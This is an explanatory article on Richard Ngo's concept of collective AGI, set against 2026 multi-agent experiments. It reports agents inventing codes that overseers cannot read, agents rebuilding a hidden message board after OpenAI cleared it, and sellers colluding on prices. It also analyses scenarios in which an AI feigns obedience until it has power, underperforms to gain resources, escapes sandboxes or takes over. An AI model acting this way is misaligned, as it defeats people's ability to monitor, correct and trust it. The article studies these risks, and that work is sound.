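# Richard Ngo's "AGIs as collectives": general intelligence as many cooperating AIs

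## What is a collective AGI, and why did Ngo expect one?

A collective AGI is a group of AGIs that work together, considered as one system. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks, including new ones, about as well as people. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have mostly pictured a single, very capable machine. The idea of a collective is instead about what many such machines, often copies of one trained model, could achieve together, much as a research field achieves what no single scientist could.

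Richard Ngo, who put the idea in this form, is an independent AI researcher and philosopher. He previously worked as a research engineer at DeepMind and on the governance team at OpenAI. He also designed the AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) asked whether such a group would be safer than a single AGI that could match the whole group's output of high-level intellectual work, such as scientific research and strategic decisions. He posted the short essay, which has no experiments, in May 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. It is the fourth of six posts in *Shaping safer goals*, a sequence about making AI systems think in safer ways without first specifying exactly what they should want. Ngo called the techniques in the sequence "speculative brainstorming".

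Ngo first used the term "population AGI". He later changed "population" to "collective" to match the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though a few sentences of the post still say "population". The two terms match only loosely. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* defines Bostrom's term as many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". That is a very high standard, because current systems include universities, companies and whole scientific communities. Bostrom's smaller intellects could be people, if their institutions improved enough. Ngo's term sets no standard of performance, but it does require every member to be a generally intelligent AI. Ten AGIs sharing notes would be a collective AGI, though they would fall far short of a collective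 superintelligence.

### From one model to many

Ngo thought developers would end up with a group of AIs whichever way they trained them. Even if a developer trains one AGI by itself, training is the expensive part. The trained model is a file of numbers, so running another copy takes only more hardware. If one copy does useful work, it is worth running a thousand.

A thousand instances answering unrelated requests barely form a collective. Ngo next considers work that produces new knowledge, where one instance may find something that another needs. Letting the two communicate saves the second instance from having to find it again, so a developer who wants results will connect them.

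Alternatively, AGI could emerge from a group of AIs from the start. Ngo saw "a reasonably high probability" that developers would train AGI in a multi-agent setting, where AIs compete or cooperate with one another. Agents trained this way would already have practice dealing with other AIs, and a developer who measured only each agent's intelligence would miss what they could do together. This route has developed more slowly. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes many multi-agent systems of the time as ordinary models with elaborate prompts, though Epoch AI expected joint training to replace them.

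In an interview two years later, Ngo himself gave a reason to doubt the importance of collectives. When Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, asked him how much collectives matter, Ngo answered that training works best end to end, when one feedback signal adjusts a whole system and shapes all its parts to fit together. He therefore expected one system to be much more efficient than several separate systems trying to cooperate. But this argument mainly concerns how developers will build each member of a collective. Once they have the best single system they can train, the cheapest way to get more work out of it may still be to run many copies of it.

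To show why the group matters, Ngo compared humans with chimpanzees. Although each human is generally intelligent, no single human was clever enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees. Millions of humans did it together through cultural evolution, in which people pass on what they know, others alter it and pass it on again, and knowledge grows far beyond what anyone could work out alone. Someone who tested one human, raised alone in a forest, would have badly underestimated the danger humans posed to chimpanzees.

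The comparison is a good one, but it assumes more than the copying argument does. Chimpanzees also live in groups, but a million of them in close contact would not have built ships, because contact helps only creatures that are good at learning from one another. The human group advantage therefore depends on an individual ability. For AIs to gain the same advantage, they must be able to learn what other AIs have found out and retain it. A person can remember a trick learned from a colleague for life, but unless someone retrains the model, a language-model agent ordinarily keeps it only while it stays in the text the agent is working from or in a file the agent will look up again. Whatever culture today's agents have is stored mostly in shared documents and databases.

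Culture also depends on variety, and copies of the same model have little of it. In experiments reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers started 30 agents at once on the same model and asked them to build a game. Eighteen gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When a group asked to make something impressive split up to work on individual projects, more than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

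Anthropic also tested knowledge sharing directly by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, in matters such as hiring or buying property. The facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew pointed to the right one. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. For most of these models, letting the agents communicate was far from enough to make them pool what they knew. The gap between Mythos 5 and the rest suggests that more capable members pool knowledge better, roughly as Ngo had predicted.

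He made that prediction in September 2020, in the "Superintelligence" part of his longer report *AGI Safety from First Principles*. He named three things that contribute little to AI progress before human-level AGI but would contribute a great deal after it: replication, cultural learning and recursive improvement. Replication is the copying argument with one addition. Human-level AIs should be able to break a hard task into easier subtasks, so a group of copies could complete tasks too complex for the original, as well as more tasks of the kind it could already do. Ngo accepted that coordination problems might limit such a group, but he expected AGIs to surpass people at the skills coordination requires, such as using language and modelling other minds. Cultural learning lets each member build on what the others have discovered, and he saw little reason to think that humans had reached the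 limit of that ability.

Ngo used the term recursive improvement for AIs advancing AI research and so producing better successors, which advance it further. Older discussions described a lone machine rewriting its own source code, whereas his version looks more like a laboratory staffed by copies. He concluded that because duplication is easy and useful, collective AGIs should be the "default expectation" for how superintelligence would be deployed. This is a much stronger claim than in his May post, where he wrote only that people would "eventually" end up dealing with a collective.

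Nobody has yet shown how strongly the three effects reinforce each other. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which looks at the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, lists as an open question whether division of labour could compound inside an AI collective. Specialisation would make the members more effective, which would free resources they could use to become more productive and specialise further.

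### Modules, services and members

Ngo did not count every AI system with cooperating parts as a collective, and he excluded two kinds. The first is a single AGI made of modules, a network that developers train as a whole and whose parts handle different functions. The second is what Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called Comprehensive AI Services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to imagining advanced AI as a mind with goals. He pictured a growing range of AI services that perform tasks people want done, including developing new services. Together, the services could do everything people expect of a superintelligence. They would not need a central agent, though agents would be among the things they produced.

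Ngo named four differences. The first is that training shapes the behaviour of each member of a collective individually, with no central training on one shared objective. The members cooperate, during training or afterwards, because cooperating benefits each of them. This difference distinguishes a collective only from the single modular AGI.

The other three differences distinguish a collective from both modules and services. Its members are similar and may start out identical, unlike a vision module and a planning module. Every member is generally intelligent, so it can take over another's role when the work requires it, whereas a translation service cannot fill in for a service that designs circuits. Each member might also have its own goals on an arbitrarily large scale. That possibility separates a collective from Drexler's services, but Ngo wrote only "might", so a group whose members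 have no goals beyond their current task would still count as a collective.

The requirement that each member have general ability excludes the possibility that general intelligence first appears in a network of narrower agents with complementary skills. Others take this possibility seriously, and the later paper *Distributional AGI Safety* examines it.

### One AI or many?

In a comment on Ngo's post, Donald Hobson doubted that the line between one AI and several "carves reality at the joints". He granted that some systems are plainly one AI and others plainly a population, but thought many real cases would be a mixture. His example was iterated distillation and amplification, a proposed training method in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate a person assisted by copies of its previous version. The result may be a single neural network, but if it imitates perfectly, it behaves like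 an exponentially large number of people consulting one another.

The difficulty is worse with copies, because they can be similar to any degree. Hobson drew up a nine-step scale that starts with two instances whose networks and memories are identical. A few steps along are instances that run the same network but share no memories, and at the far end are systems with different architectures. An operator can move along part of this scale in an afternoon by pausing an agent mid-task, duplicating it with its memories, and giving the two different work, with no obvious moment at which one AI becomes two.

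Hobson also suggested some ways to make the concept sharper. One is to ask whether the parts have different ultimate goals, so that an observer would need game theory to describe their dealings. Another is to ask whether two sets of computers would both keep pursuing something if every cable between them were cut. These tests can give different answers. A team of identical agents with a single assignment is one AI by the first test but many by the second, since an agent that loses contact with the others can usually continue its own part of the job.

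Ngo conceded some of this in a footnote to the September report, agreeing that the distinction might not always make sense because the modules of a single AGI could be very intelligent themselves. He kept it because he thought a single AGI was unlikely to contain hundreds or thousands of modules that were each generally intelligent, so in practice people would be able to tell which kind of system they had. That seems a fair defence of a working distinction, but it depends on a guess about how engineers will build these systems.

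### Agent teams in 2026

By late 2026 developers were running groups of copies on serious intellectual work. The best-documented case is the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting its proof so that a computer can check every step. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians expected the formalization to take years. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and four colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that one researcher and dozens of agents did it in 11 days. The agents produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) and 13 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

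The early failures matter as much for Ngo's argument as the success. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort recovered when they moved to Prove2Me, a platform on which a shared graph links each theorem to the smaller theorems it depends on. Agents could look up which pieces were ready for work and search for results that others had already proved. So the copies needed a shared store of knowledge as well as their own ability, and in this case people had designed it for them.

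Anthropic did a second run without the platform or the researcher. Martin describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that used a general-purpose database to claim tasks and share notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as the first run, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. Not all of this can be credited to the number of agents, because the team also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove, most of them milestones on the way to the theorem, and 47 lemmas that the earlier effort had already proved. Anthropic also gives no figure for a single agent working alone, so readers can't measure how much the group added.

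A proof also suits a collective unusually well because it divides into pieces and Lean checks each one, so the agents don't have to trust each other's work. Bostrom had expected collective superintelligence to be especially good at tasks that split into parts for parallel work, according to the summary of his chapter in the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*.

Ngo's argument also depends on copies achieving more when they communicate than when they work apart. This is harder to establish than the ease of copying, and does not follow from it. Anthropic compared the two approaches by having agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In one version, 45 coordinated agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, while in the other, each agent independently searched a section of code researchers had assigned it. With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinated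 agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

The coordinated group therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. But roughly half of its finds were outside the core directories, and the independent agents had been told to search inside them. Within those directories, the two methods performed about equally well. So part of the apparent advantage, perhaps most of it, came from the freedom to search elsewhere, which agents that don't communicate could also be given. Coordination did change how the agents worked. They built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results. Anthropic predicts that this kind of specialisation will prove better in future, but it did not clearly do so in this experiment.

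An agent that misses a flaw while bug hunting does no harm to the other agents' searches. Coordination was harder when the parts of a task depended on one another. Anthropic gave groups of agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, and every version was bad. With two older models, agents edited the same files and then abandoned much of the work when their changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by keeping largely to their own files, so they hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in that test, both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Telling the agents to form a hierarchy under a chief executive made little difference.

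These teams partly fit Ngo's definition. Their members are more alike than he required, since all 1,000 agents in the second Fermat run used one model. They also have general ability, at least in the sense that any agent could have planned, written proofs or taken the lead. Their motives for cooperating fit less well. Ngo expected members to cooperate because it suited their own incentives, whereas the Fermat helpers cooperated because their prompt told them to expect work from the lead. The 45 bug hunters, who had identical instructions, a forum and no boss, came closer to what he described. Even so, Ngo's comparison with human collaboration was about peers, and Anthropic's researchers found that agents stumble when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with goals of their own. They work together well when they can treat one another as tools.

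Neither account gives any sign that the members had large goals of their own, either. The Fermat team completed the task it was given and stopped, which is close to what Drexler meant by a service. For now, developers have built AIs resembling the members of Ngo's collective and use them roughly as Drexler described.

Joint training could also blur the line between a collective AGI and a single one. If developers reward a whole team for its shared result, they will be training its members centrally on one objective, which is how Ngo described the modules of a single AGI. A team of 1,000 trained this way would be a single system with a thousand generally intelligent parts, a case Ngo set aside in a footnote as unlikely.

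## Is a collective easier to understand, correct and restrict than a single AI?

Ngo thought the danger of a collective AGI would depend mainly on how developers train its members. For a given kind of training, he found it much less clear whether people should prefer a collective or a single AGI that can do the same work. He hoped a collective would be easier to understand, expected it to be easier to reorganise, and thought it might well be harder to retrain. He also compared the two on agency, which raises questions about goals and power.

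### Reading the messages

The members of a collective need a shared language to communicate, and people may be able to read it too. The modules of a single AGI can develop private ways of passing signals during training, which people would have to decode from the numbers inside the network. Ngo noted that human language carries far less information than human thought, but that AIs need not have the same limit, since developers could let them exchange data at any rate. He suggested that limiting that rate might make a collective easier to interpret.

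Messages show only what the members pass on, though, and anything else a member works out stays hidden inside its neural network. The contrast with a single AI has also weakened since 2020, because a single language model now commonly writes out its reasoning before it answers, which gives people some text to read there too.

In a comment on Ngo's post, Hobson agreed that a narrow channel helps an observer see which information matters most. If the AIs have one vital bit and gigabytes of slightly useful data, a one-bit limit leaves room only for the vital bit. But Hobson added that a tight limit also rewards compression, and well-compressed data looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it.

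Suppose two AIs run a chemical plant, and one may send the other a single bit every hour. They have agreed that 1 means "pressure is rising in the second tank, so open the valve". A person watching the channel can't tell what a 1 means without knowing this agreement, because they would see the same 1 if the AIs had agreed that it meant "the inspector has left".

Longer messages have the same problem. Say an AI has four possible reports, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The shortest code on average labels them 0, 10, 110 and 111, which takes 1.75 bits per report instead of 2. At every point in the stream, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Hobson's point was that AIs with limited bandwidth will compress their messages until even the recipient can barely do better than chance at guessing the next bit. Codebreakers look for regular patterns, but compression removes them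 because any regular pattern can be used to shorten the message.

Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to this in *GlossoGen*. Two language-model agents had to treat an invented alien. One could see the symptoms and act on the creature, while the other had the treatment instructions, so they had to communicate. Some pairs could use 2,000 characters per round and others 150. Some pairs could also discuss their performance between rounds in a "postmortem" channel with no character limit.

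Agents allowed 2,000 characters kept writing in English, while those allowed 150 characters and a postmortem often invented codes. For example, one instruction was to sound a gentle tone near all six of the creature's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. The best run with Claude Opus 4.7 shortened this to "TONE6lg12 bell-ring", and the best run with GPT 5.4 shortened it to "@L12gA". The researchers measured how unpredictable the messages were for an older model trained on English. The average score was about 320 with the 2,000-character limit and no postmortem, and about 1,700 with the 150-character limit and a postmortem. Different runs of the same model produced different codes. Nobody had retrained the agents or given them any reason to hide what they were saying.

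Still, an overseer could learn much of the code from a record of the postmortem, where the agents agreed on their conventions. New agents also learned codes just by studying earlier messages and the actions that went with them, and they did better the more rounds they saw. An AI monitor could presumably learn the same way, but not reliably. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one agent with a newcomer, one GPT 5.4 team succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 85% for the original pair, but one Opus team succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 94% for the original pair.

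Those agents changed their language without any change to their networks, and training can push language further. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved that when reinforcement learning rewards a model only for a correct final answer, the reward sets no limit on how far the model's language can move from human language, whereas training on a fixed set of example texts does. They then trained three small models on school mathematics problems and had other models guess each answer from part of the reasoning. For two of the three, reasoning learned through reward was harder to follow than reasoning learned from examples. Separately trained versions of the same model also had more trouble following one another. The third model showed almost no such drift. It could already solve many of the problems, which fits the researchers' view that drift comes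 with learning something new.

Sullivan and Koller also proved that capping this drift lowers the best reward a model can achieve. This result is weaker than it sounds because their measure covers answers as well as reasoning. On problems people usually get wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as having drifted from human language, even if every sentence it writes is clear.

Their experiments concern a model's own reasoning. Messages between agents have an extra safeguard because the recipient must understand them, but a recipient that trains alongside the sender can adapt as the sender's language changes. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents that had learned to communicate in human language drifted substantially from it once training rewarded only task success. It also raises the more worrying possibility that messages could remain grammatical while their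 real meaning depends on internal states that people can't see.

Developers have some control over whether AIs' messages to each other stay readable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls invented codes "typically undesirable" in systems of language models, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a training method, Optima, that rewards messages for task success, brevity and readability. A penalty on long messages needn't make them obscure. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) reports that models trained with one such penalty communicated increasingly efficiently with people. Brevity seems to be a danger mainly when nothing in the training depends on a person understanding the messages.

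However, Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that training agents to cooperate on a limited budget of tokens and turns may make their messages less interpretable. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) goes further by having one agent pass its internal states directly to another, which leaves people no text to read. This is the high-bandwidth option Ngo mentioned. The researchers could compress these messages to the length of eight tokens while keeping performance competitive, and cut communication delays by a factor of up to 24.

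A narrow channel can also make the collective worse at its job. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) describes two agents that each know the type of one connector and must judge whether the two types match. Each puts the chance at 50%. If they can share only these estimates, they learn nothing, but if each names its connector's type, they know the answer.

Ngo was right that messages between agents give people something to inspect, but limiting those messages very tightly looks like a poor way to keep them readable. Giving agents enough room to write in plain English and rewarding them for doing so looks more promising, though developers would pay for the extra words in every exchange.

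### Changing how a group works

How well a group solves a problem depends partly on its procedures. For example, the format of a debate affects how well the debaters can test a claim. In a single AGI, the arrangement of the modules plays this role, and it is fixed during training. A collective could redesign its procedures whenever it found a better way to pass information among its members.

Ngo accepted that a collective with this flexibility loses some of the efficiency that a single system gains from end-to-end training. He thought a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating. But people can improve how they coordinate far more easily than they can improve how their brains work.

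Hobson doubted that this second comparison carries over to AI. Many of the things that make brains hard to modify don't apply to software, and he found no evidence in Ngo's post that an AGI's internal structure must be hard to change. Hobson has a point, since an engineer can copy a network, alter the copy, test it and delete it if it fails, which a surgeon can't do with a brain. But the engineer still has to know what to alter, and usually changes a network by training it further, whereas anyone can change a team's procedures by rewriting a page of instructions. So Ngo's claim seems right about present engineering, but it may not hold for every future AI.

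The alien experiment shows both the value of this flexibility and its limits. Under the tight character limit, agents generally failed without a postmortem. With one, they could agree on new conventions and succeed in a minority of runs. Two weaker models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, gained nothing from the postmortem. So a group that is free to reorganise itself also needs members capable of finding a better arrangement. In Anthropic's Fermat project, people gave the agents their better arrangement.

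Flexibility doesn't automatically make a collective safer, either. The postmortem that helped the agents succeed also helped them move away from English. A rule that exists only as an instruction works only as long as the agents follow it. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a team whose members worked in parallel on separate sets of files, though this separation was "a working convention rather than an enforced restriction". Such a convention may be enough to stop honest workers from getting in each other's way, but a developer who doesn't trust the agents needs software that blocks the forbidden action.

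### Retraining a team

Ngo wrote that developers could give a single AGI new goals by training it on a new objective, the same way they had trained it on the old one. Retraining a collective might be harder because its members produce results together. Developers would have to work out how much each member contributed so that each could learn from its own part, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

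For example, two warehouse robots might share a reward of one point for every parcel delivered. Each delivers 10 parcels an hour, so the team earns 20 points an hour. The second robot then tries using the freight lift, which with practice would let it deliver 20 an hour. At first it delivers only 4 and blocks the corridor, which slows the first robot to 8, so the team's reward falls to 12. Training makes behaviour less likely when a low reward follows it, so the second robot stops trying the lift, and the team never reaches the 30 points an hour it could have earned. The low reward also counts against the first robot's behaviour, even though the second robot caused the drop.

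Ngo took this difficulty from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017), which studied pairs of agents in simple maze games. The paper describes a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns something useful and the other ends up doing little because trying new actions would get in the first one's way. It compares this to a football team rewarded for goals, where the weaker player learns not to shoot because the result is worse on average when that player does. The problem appeared even when one central learner controlled both agents, so central training doesn't necessarily remove it.

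Their solution was to represent the team's value as a sum of individual values:

Q(team) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + …

Here Q(team) is the team's expected total future reward, h₁ is everything the first agent has observed so far, and a₁ is the action it takes. Without data on how much each agent contributes, training adjusts the individual terms until their sum predicts the team's reward. Each agent then chooses the action with the highest value in its own term. In the warehouse, this would help separate the effect of using the lift from that of the first robot's ordinary work.

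In the maze games, this method performed much better than training the agents centrally or entirely separately. But a sum of individual scores can't represent every kind of teamwork. Suppose two robots earn one point if they lift a crate together and nothing otherwise. No pair of individual scores can add up to one when both lift and to zero in every other case.

Sunehag and colleagues also got better results when the agents shared the same network weights, so that anything one learned, the other learned too. Copies start with the same weights, which could make a collective of them easier to retrain than Ngo feared. He worried that it would be especially hard, because developers who had trained one agent by itself might have neglected methods for training groups. But they could retrain one copy alone and replace all the others with it. That might fix a fault that shows up in each member's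 individual behaviour, but it wouldn't teach the members to work together, and a group can have faults that none of its members has.

Training for teams of language models is still at an early stage. According to Anderson, public information about the leading laboratories shows only subagent training, which prepares agents to work under an orchestrator. Recent research often focuses on training the orchestrator. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains it to divide a question into subtasks and assign each one to an agent from a pool, based on the agents' abilities, costs and tools. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses feedback from subagents to guide the orchestrator's individual decisions, alongside a reward for the final result. Training only the orchestrator avoids much of the problem of dividing credit among many learners.

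Methods for assigning credit to individual messages are even less developed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found this to be the sparsest part of the work it reviewed. One method, C3, alters the context and compares what would have happened to estimate how much a message contributed. Another, Agent Q-Mix, trains agents to decide whom to communicate with, using an objective developed from Sunehag and colleagues' approach.

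Better measurement could create a new problem. Anderson warns that agents rewarded for their apparent contributions have a reason to exaggerate their own work, let others do the hard parts, or hide what they did so that nobody else can claim credit for it. Ngo's concern about retraining has therefore held up well, at least for training a whole team on a shared task.

### Keeping members apart

Ngo ended his essay by promising an argument that collectives might be safer because people could deploy them in more constrained ways. He made it in the next post of the sequence, in September 2020. The argument concerns sandboxing, or limiting an AI's access to the outside world. Ngo doubted that people could secure every workplace against a superintelligent AGI, but he thought they might not need to.

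He assumed that the tasks that need the most intelligence usually need the least contact with the world. For example, an AI could discover a scientific theory in a sealed environment and send out only short texts, whereas a personal assistant needs frequent internet access but gains much less from superhuman ability. If developers could adjust how much intelligence an AI applied to each task, they could reduce the danger without losing much usefulness.

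Ngo thought a single AGI would be difficult to restrict. Removing part of a standard neural network generally means retraining it, and limiting its memory or thinking time could make it worse at simple jobs as well as hard ones. With a collective, developers could use fewer members and restrict contact between groups.

He gave energy production as an example. The full collective would work out the physics of a better power source in almost complete isolation. Smaller groups would design the power plants, testing prototypes and working more closely with people. Still smaller groups would supervise the plants day to day. To create such a group, developers would copy the members with the relevant knowledge and separate the copies from the rest. The proposal depends on a small group being much less dangerous than the whole collective but able to run one plant nearly as well.

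Ngo saw that his plan could fail if the full collective designed a plant with deliberate security flaws and shared the design with every member, so that a small group could exploit the flaws later. Developers could take the small groups from a version of the collective that had never considered such a scheme, but this would be very hard if the collective knew enough about people to predict how they would use it. Ngo preferred to withhold detailed information about human society from the full collective and to shut down the small groups before they could report back. But even permitted outputs could carry hidden information. He presented the proposal as an extra layer of security and said it was not a primary solution to the safety problem.

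The most direct objection was that one member might already be too dangerous. Ngo expected that people could contain an AI as intelligent as any hundred humans put together, provided it couldn't communicate with the rest of the collective beforehand. A commenter imagined such an AI designing and building a power plant, and roughly guessed the probabilities of several outcomes, which could occur together. The AI would build a rapport with the people around it (98%), convince several that it was more trustworthy than their own bosses and politicians (90%), and persuade its handlers to give it more power or freedom (80%). It might also spread political ideas that suited it (50%) or escape and copy itself elsewhere (30%). Most of these outcomes require only conversation, which an AI could hardly avoid while working with people to design a plant.

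Another objection was that competition would tempt companies to loosen their limits on group size little by little, since a company that used a slightly larger group than its competitors would get better results. Nobody could say exactly where the danger began, because that would depend on the security measures and on what the AI could control. An AI might also perform badly on purpose so that people would give it more resources. Ngo suggested keeping the AGI's code confidential and renting it out through cloud platforms, with the tightest restrictions on the full collective. That would stop customers from removing the limits themselves, but competing cloud companies would still have to agree to enforce them.

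Developers can now vary the intelligence they use more simply, by choosing a stronger or weaker model. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, the orchestrator chooses the model for each subagent. The subagent can't see the orchestrator's conversation and works only from the instructions, notes and files it receives. Part of Ngo's proposal is therefore now ordinary engineering practice, used mainly to organise work. But choosing a weaker model doesn't require a collective, so collectives have lost some of the advantage he saw in them.

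Separation also has to hold when the agents try to communicate. Anderson describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently created a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Even perfect separation would remove only the abilities that members gain from one another, and on some tasks, such as Anthropic's bug hunt, those gains may be small.

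## Would a collective be less driven by goals, and could it still take over?

Arguments that AGI could be dangerous usually assume that it has agency, meaning that it plans and acts to achieve its own goals. Ngo called the comparison between a collective and a single AGI on this point "a tricky one", but thought a collective would probably have less agency than an equally intelligent single AGI, because members with different goals would push the group in different directions. However, competition between members could also drive the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, as competition between companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. If the collective was also hard to retrain, developers might not know how to stop this.

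A group can have little agency and still do a lot of damage. Ten fishing crews that can't agree on a plan may empty a bay faster than a single owner would, because the owner has a reason to leave some fish.

Anthropic saw this on a small scale when it asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Rivals can also unite at someone else's expense. In a pricing game, Anthropic told each of three to eight sellers to maximise its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

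### When a group acts as one agent

In *AGI safety from first principles*, his September 2020 report on why AGI might threaten humanity's existence, Ngo described agency as six traits, all matters of degree. A highly agentic system understands that it is part of the world and can affect it. It considers many plans, including long ones, and judges them by their outcomes. It takes account of distant and long-term effects. It is unified behind the plan it chooses, and it adapts that plan when circumstances change. A calculator probably has none of these traits, while a GPS navigator judges plans by their outcomes to a small degree, because it sends drivers around traffic.

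Ngo thought even a very intelligent AI might not pursue its goals on a large scale. In reply to a reader, he gave the example of someone who wants a coffee. Ordering ten would raise the chance that at least one arrives, but people normally just want to get a coffee, not to maximize the probability of having one. An AI that treated all its goals this way would have little reason to seek power.

A group can have the six traits even if no single neural network has all of them. Ngo thought a group's agency would depend largely on how its members had interacted in training. Members that had learned mainly to cooperate would be more likely to act as one agent, even if none of them was very agentic alone. Competition in training would make the group less coherent, but it might also make each member seek influence more, since influence had helped it beat the others. Such a group could still take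 over the world, much as humanity did over thousands of years without a plan.

Members might also have no experience of each other. Even then, misaligned AGIs with very different goals would have a reason to work together as long as people and aligned AGIs held most of the power. Ngo noted that they could offer each other assurances that people can't, such as sending a possible ally a copy of themselves to inspect. But they couldn't show sincerity by putting themselves in physical danger, as people can, and greater intelligence might help more with lying than with detecting lies.

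Copies of one agent should understand each other well and largely share goals, so people might be able to predict what the group will pursue by studying the original. But a group of specialists could be much more agentic than any of its members, so it might be safer to deploy only a few of them at a time.

This is a problem for the argument Ngo made in May. He expected a collective to be less agentic because its members might want different things, but copies are the least likely to want different things, and developers now build collectives of copies.

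### How rivals could learn to want resources

Ngo thought training mattered more than the choice between one AGI and many, but he still wanted more arguments about which to prefer. The answer could affect how developers train AIs in groups, since they may have to choose between making each AI more intelligent and running more copies so that the AIs learn to cooperate on a larger scale.

In the September report, Ngo argued that even an intelligent AI develops agency only if training selects for it. An AI that learns mainly by answering questions might come to know more than any person while having few goals of its own. An AI that learns by competing with others in a complex world would benefit from making long plans and adapting them when opponents respond. Ngo expected economic pressure to favour more agentic systems because they would be more useful.

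Ngo described how this could go wrong in *Multi-agent safety*, another post in the same sequence. Suppose developers put many AIs in a virtual world and reward them for gathering virtual food. The food is only a way to make the AIs compete, which the developers hope will teach them general skills, such as working out the physics of their world, inventing ways to communicate and forming coalitions. The AIs would learn most of this from dealing with one another, so the choice of reward would have little influence on what they came to want. Gathering resources would help them in almost any situation, and over a very long training period it could become a goal in itself.

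Developers might then give one of these AIs a little extra training to run a company, a job in which it shouldn't hoard resources for itself. The AI could drop its old goal, or it could realise that the best way to gain resources in the long term is to feign obedience until it has more power. Either way, it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thought pretence was more likely, because it requires only one more inference, whereas dropping the goal means undoing something that training had repeatedly reinforced.

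His remedy was to teach obedience much earlier. During the long training period, people would give the AIs instructions that often went against their existing goals, with large rewards for obeying. One commenter objected that the AIs might learn to obey only because it helped them survive and gain resources, which is the chief executive problem again. Ngo shared the concern but hoped the timing would help, since obedience training might start a fifth of the way through training rather than 99% of the way through. Another commenter pointed out a difficulty specific to groups. If the AIs obey a voice from the sky, one of them can climb a tree and shout "bring food", so the others will learn to distrust any instruction that isn't in exactly the format they expect from humans.

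Today's language models learn first from text rather than from long training among rivals, so current agents provide little evidence about whether Ngo was right. His argument would become much more relevant if developers started training AIs among rivals for long periods.

### Two ways to lose control

In the control section of the September report, Ngo described two kinds of disaster in which AGIs gain power. In one, a single AGI makes technological breakthroughs that let it seize control of the world. In the other, several misaligned AGIs gradually gain influence within existing economic and political systems, although none of them could take over alone.

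A collective could produce the sudden kind of takeover if it acted as one agent. A thousand copies could do the work of a large laboratory and find a decisive technology that one copy would have missed. But they would have to keep the project secret, and any member that disagreed could warn people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an AI with perfectly loyal parts could carry out secret plans more easily than a human organisation, because it would have no disgruntled employees to bribe. A collective whose members have different goals lacks that advantage.

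A gradual takeover needs no secrecy or shared plan. Members could run different companies or advise different ministries, each trying to get a little more influence than its rivals, until people depended on them too heavily to take power back. Disagreement among members would do little to prevent this, and competition might speed it up. So the divisions among members that Ngo hoped would weaken a collective protect people mainly against a sudden takeover.

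### Does less agency mean more safety?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asked Ngo in the comments what he meant by "safer". Ngo answered that the main arguments for danger depend on an AGI having certain properties, including agency, unbounded goals, reasoning that people can't interpret, and the desire and ability to improve itself. He called a system safer if it had less of these properties, because the arguments would then apply to it less. He acknowledged that reducing a property might sometimes increase the danger, or might make no difference until the reduction passed some threshold. He didn't worry much about either possibility, because he thought nobody yet understood agency well enough to judge them.

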